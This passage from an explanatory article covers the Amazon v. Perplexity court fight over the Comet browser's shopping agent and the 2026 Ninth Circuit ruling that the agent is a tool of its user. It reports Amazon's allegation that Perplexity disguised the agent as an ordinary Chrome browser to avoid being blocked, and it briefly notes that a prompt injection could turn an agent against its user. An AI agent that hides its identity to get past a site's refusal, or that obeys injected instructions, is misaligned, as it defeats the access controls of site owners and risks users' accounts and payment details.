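All this assumes that the seller is willing to deal with an agent. Amazon refused to deal with Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an optional agent, called the Assistant, that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself through a user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website, which Amazon could have used to block it. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity had agreed in 2024 to pause its shopping agent, then brought it back disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser.

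Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon said Perplexity's Assistant entered customers' accounts covertly and created security risks. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" that Amazon shows its users.

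Amazon has a legitimate security reason to block agents, but it may also have a commercial one. An agent inside a customer's account can reach her address and payment details, and a prompt injection could make it act against her. Amazon earns money from advertising that an agent may ignore, so it might want to exclude even a safe agent. A judge can hardly separate the two motives, since the same block serves both.

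On 9 March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. In her view, an Amazon account is like a gym membership, which doesn't let a member bring in a guest the gym has banned. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that about a week later, two judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while they considered the case.

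### Why the appeals court let the agent back in

On 4 August, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel lifted the injunction. Under the hacking law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The panel thought Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all.

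*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any browser. When the user asks the Assistant for help, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The panel concluded from this that the user enters Amazon's site, with the Assistant's help. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to the passages quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

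Amazon had relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Power Ventures had kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable. The panel thought Amazon's case was different because the users connected from their own computers.

The hacking law also carries criminal penalties, and McCarthy reports that the panel worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for using an agent. The panel added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

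The ruling does not establish that a customer's permission overrides a shop's refusal, because the panel found that Perplexity was not the one entering and so never had to decide the question. The panel also wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. The judges noted that there was little or no case law on who is responsible for what AI agents do, which supports Anthropic's remark on this point.

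The panel's reasoning could work against the woman with the camera. If an agent is a tool and its user is the one who acts, then the user also seems to have agreed to pay $80. The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of one word in a hacking law, so a court hearing a contract case would not have to follow them. But a company that successfully argues that its customers do the shopping will find it easier to argue that they should bear the losses.

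### What Amazon can still do

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court. It alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something inconsistent with data on Perplexity's own servers, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

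The August ruling rested on the record before the court, so it would not protect Perplexity if Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers or staff did enter Amazon's site. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November the judge thought at least one claim, about what Perplexity's employees had done, might be viable. By 1 December the judge had cut back the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

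An agent's design may therefore matter more than the customer's wishes. A browser that runs on her laptop falls within the August ruling, but a service that logs into her account from its own data centre looks more like Power Ventures, even if she gave both the same instruction.

Amazon can also use its contract with its customers, since the panel said in a footnote that its ruling did not affect Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users instead. Amazon would gain little from suing its customers, but it could close their accounts. According to Goldman, people could accidentally break the law on sites they use every day if courts enforce every such term, but a site that cannot refuse anyone has trouble fending off real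 attacks.

A shop can also block agents technically, without going to court. Constantin reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse, and nothing in the August ruling requires Amazon to let it in. Blocking depends on recognising the agent, which gives developers a reason to disguise it. Signed mandates and agent registration are meant to let honest agents identify themselves, but they also make it easy for a shop to turn those agents away. Developers will have little reason to identify their agents unless shops offer something in return, such as access or better protection in disputes.
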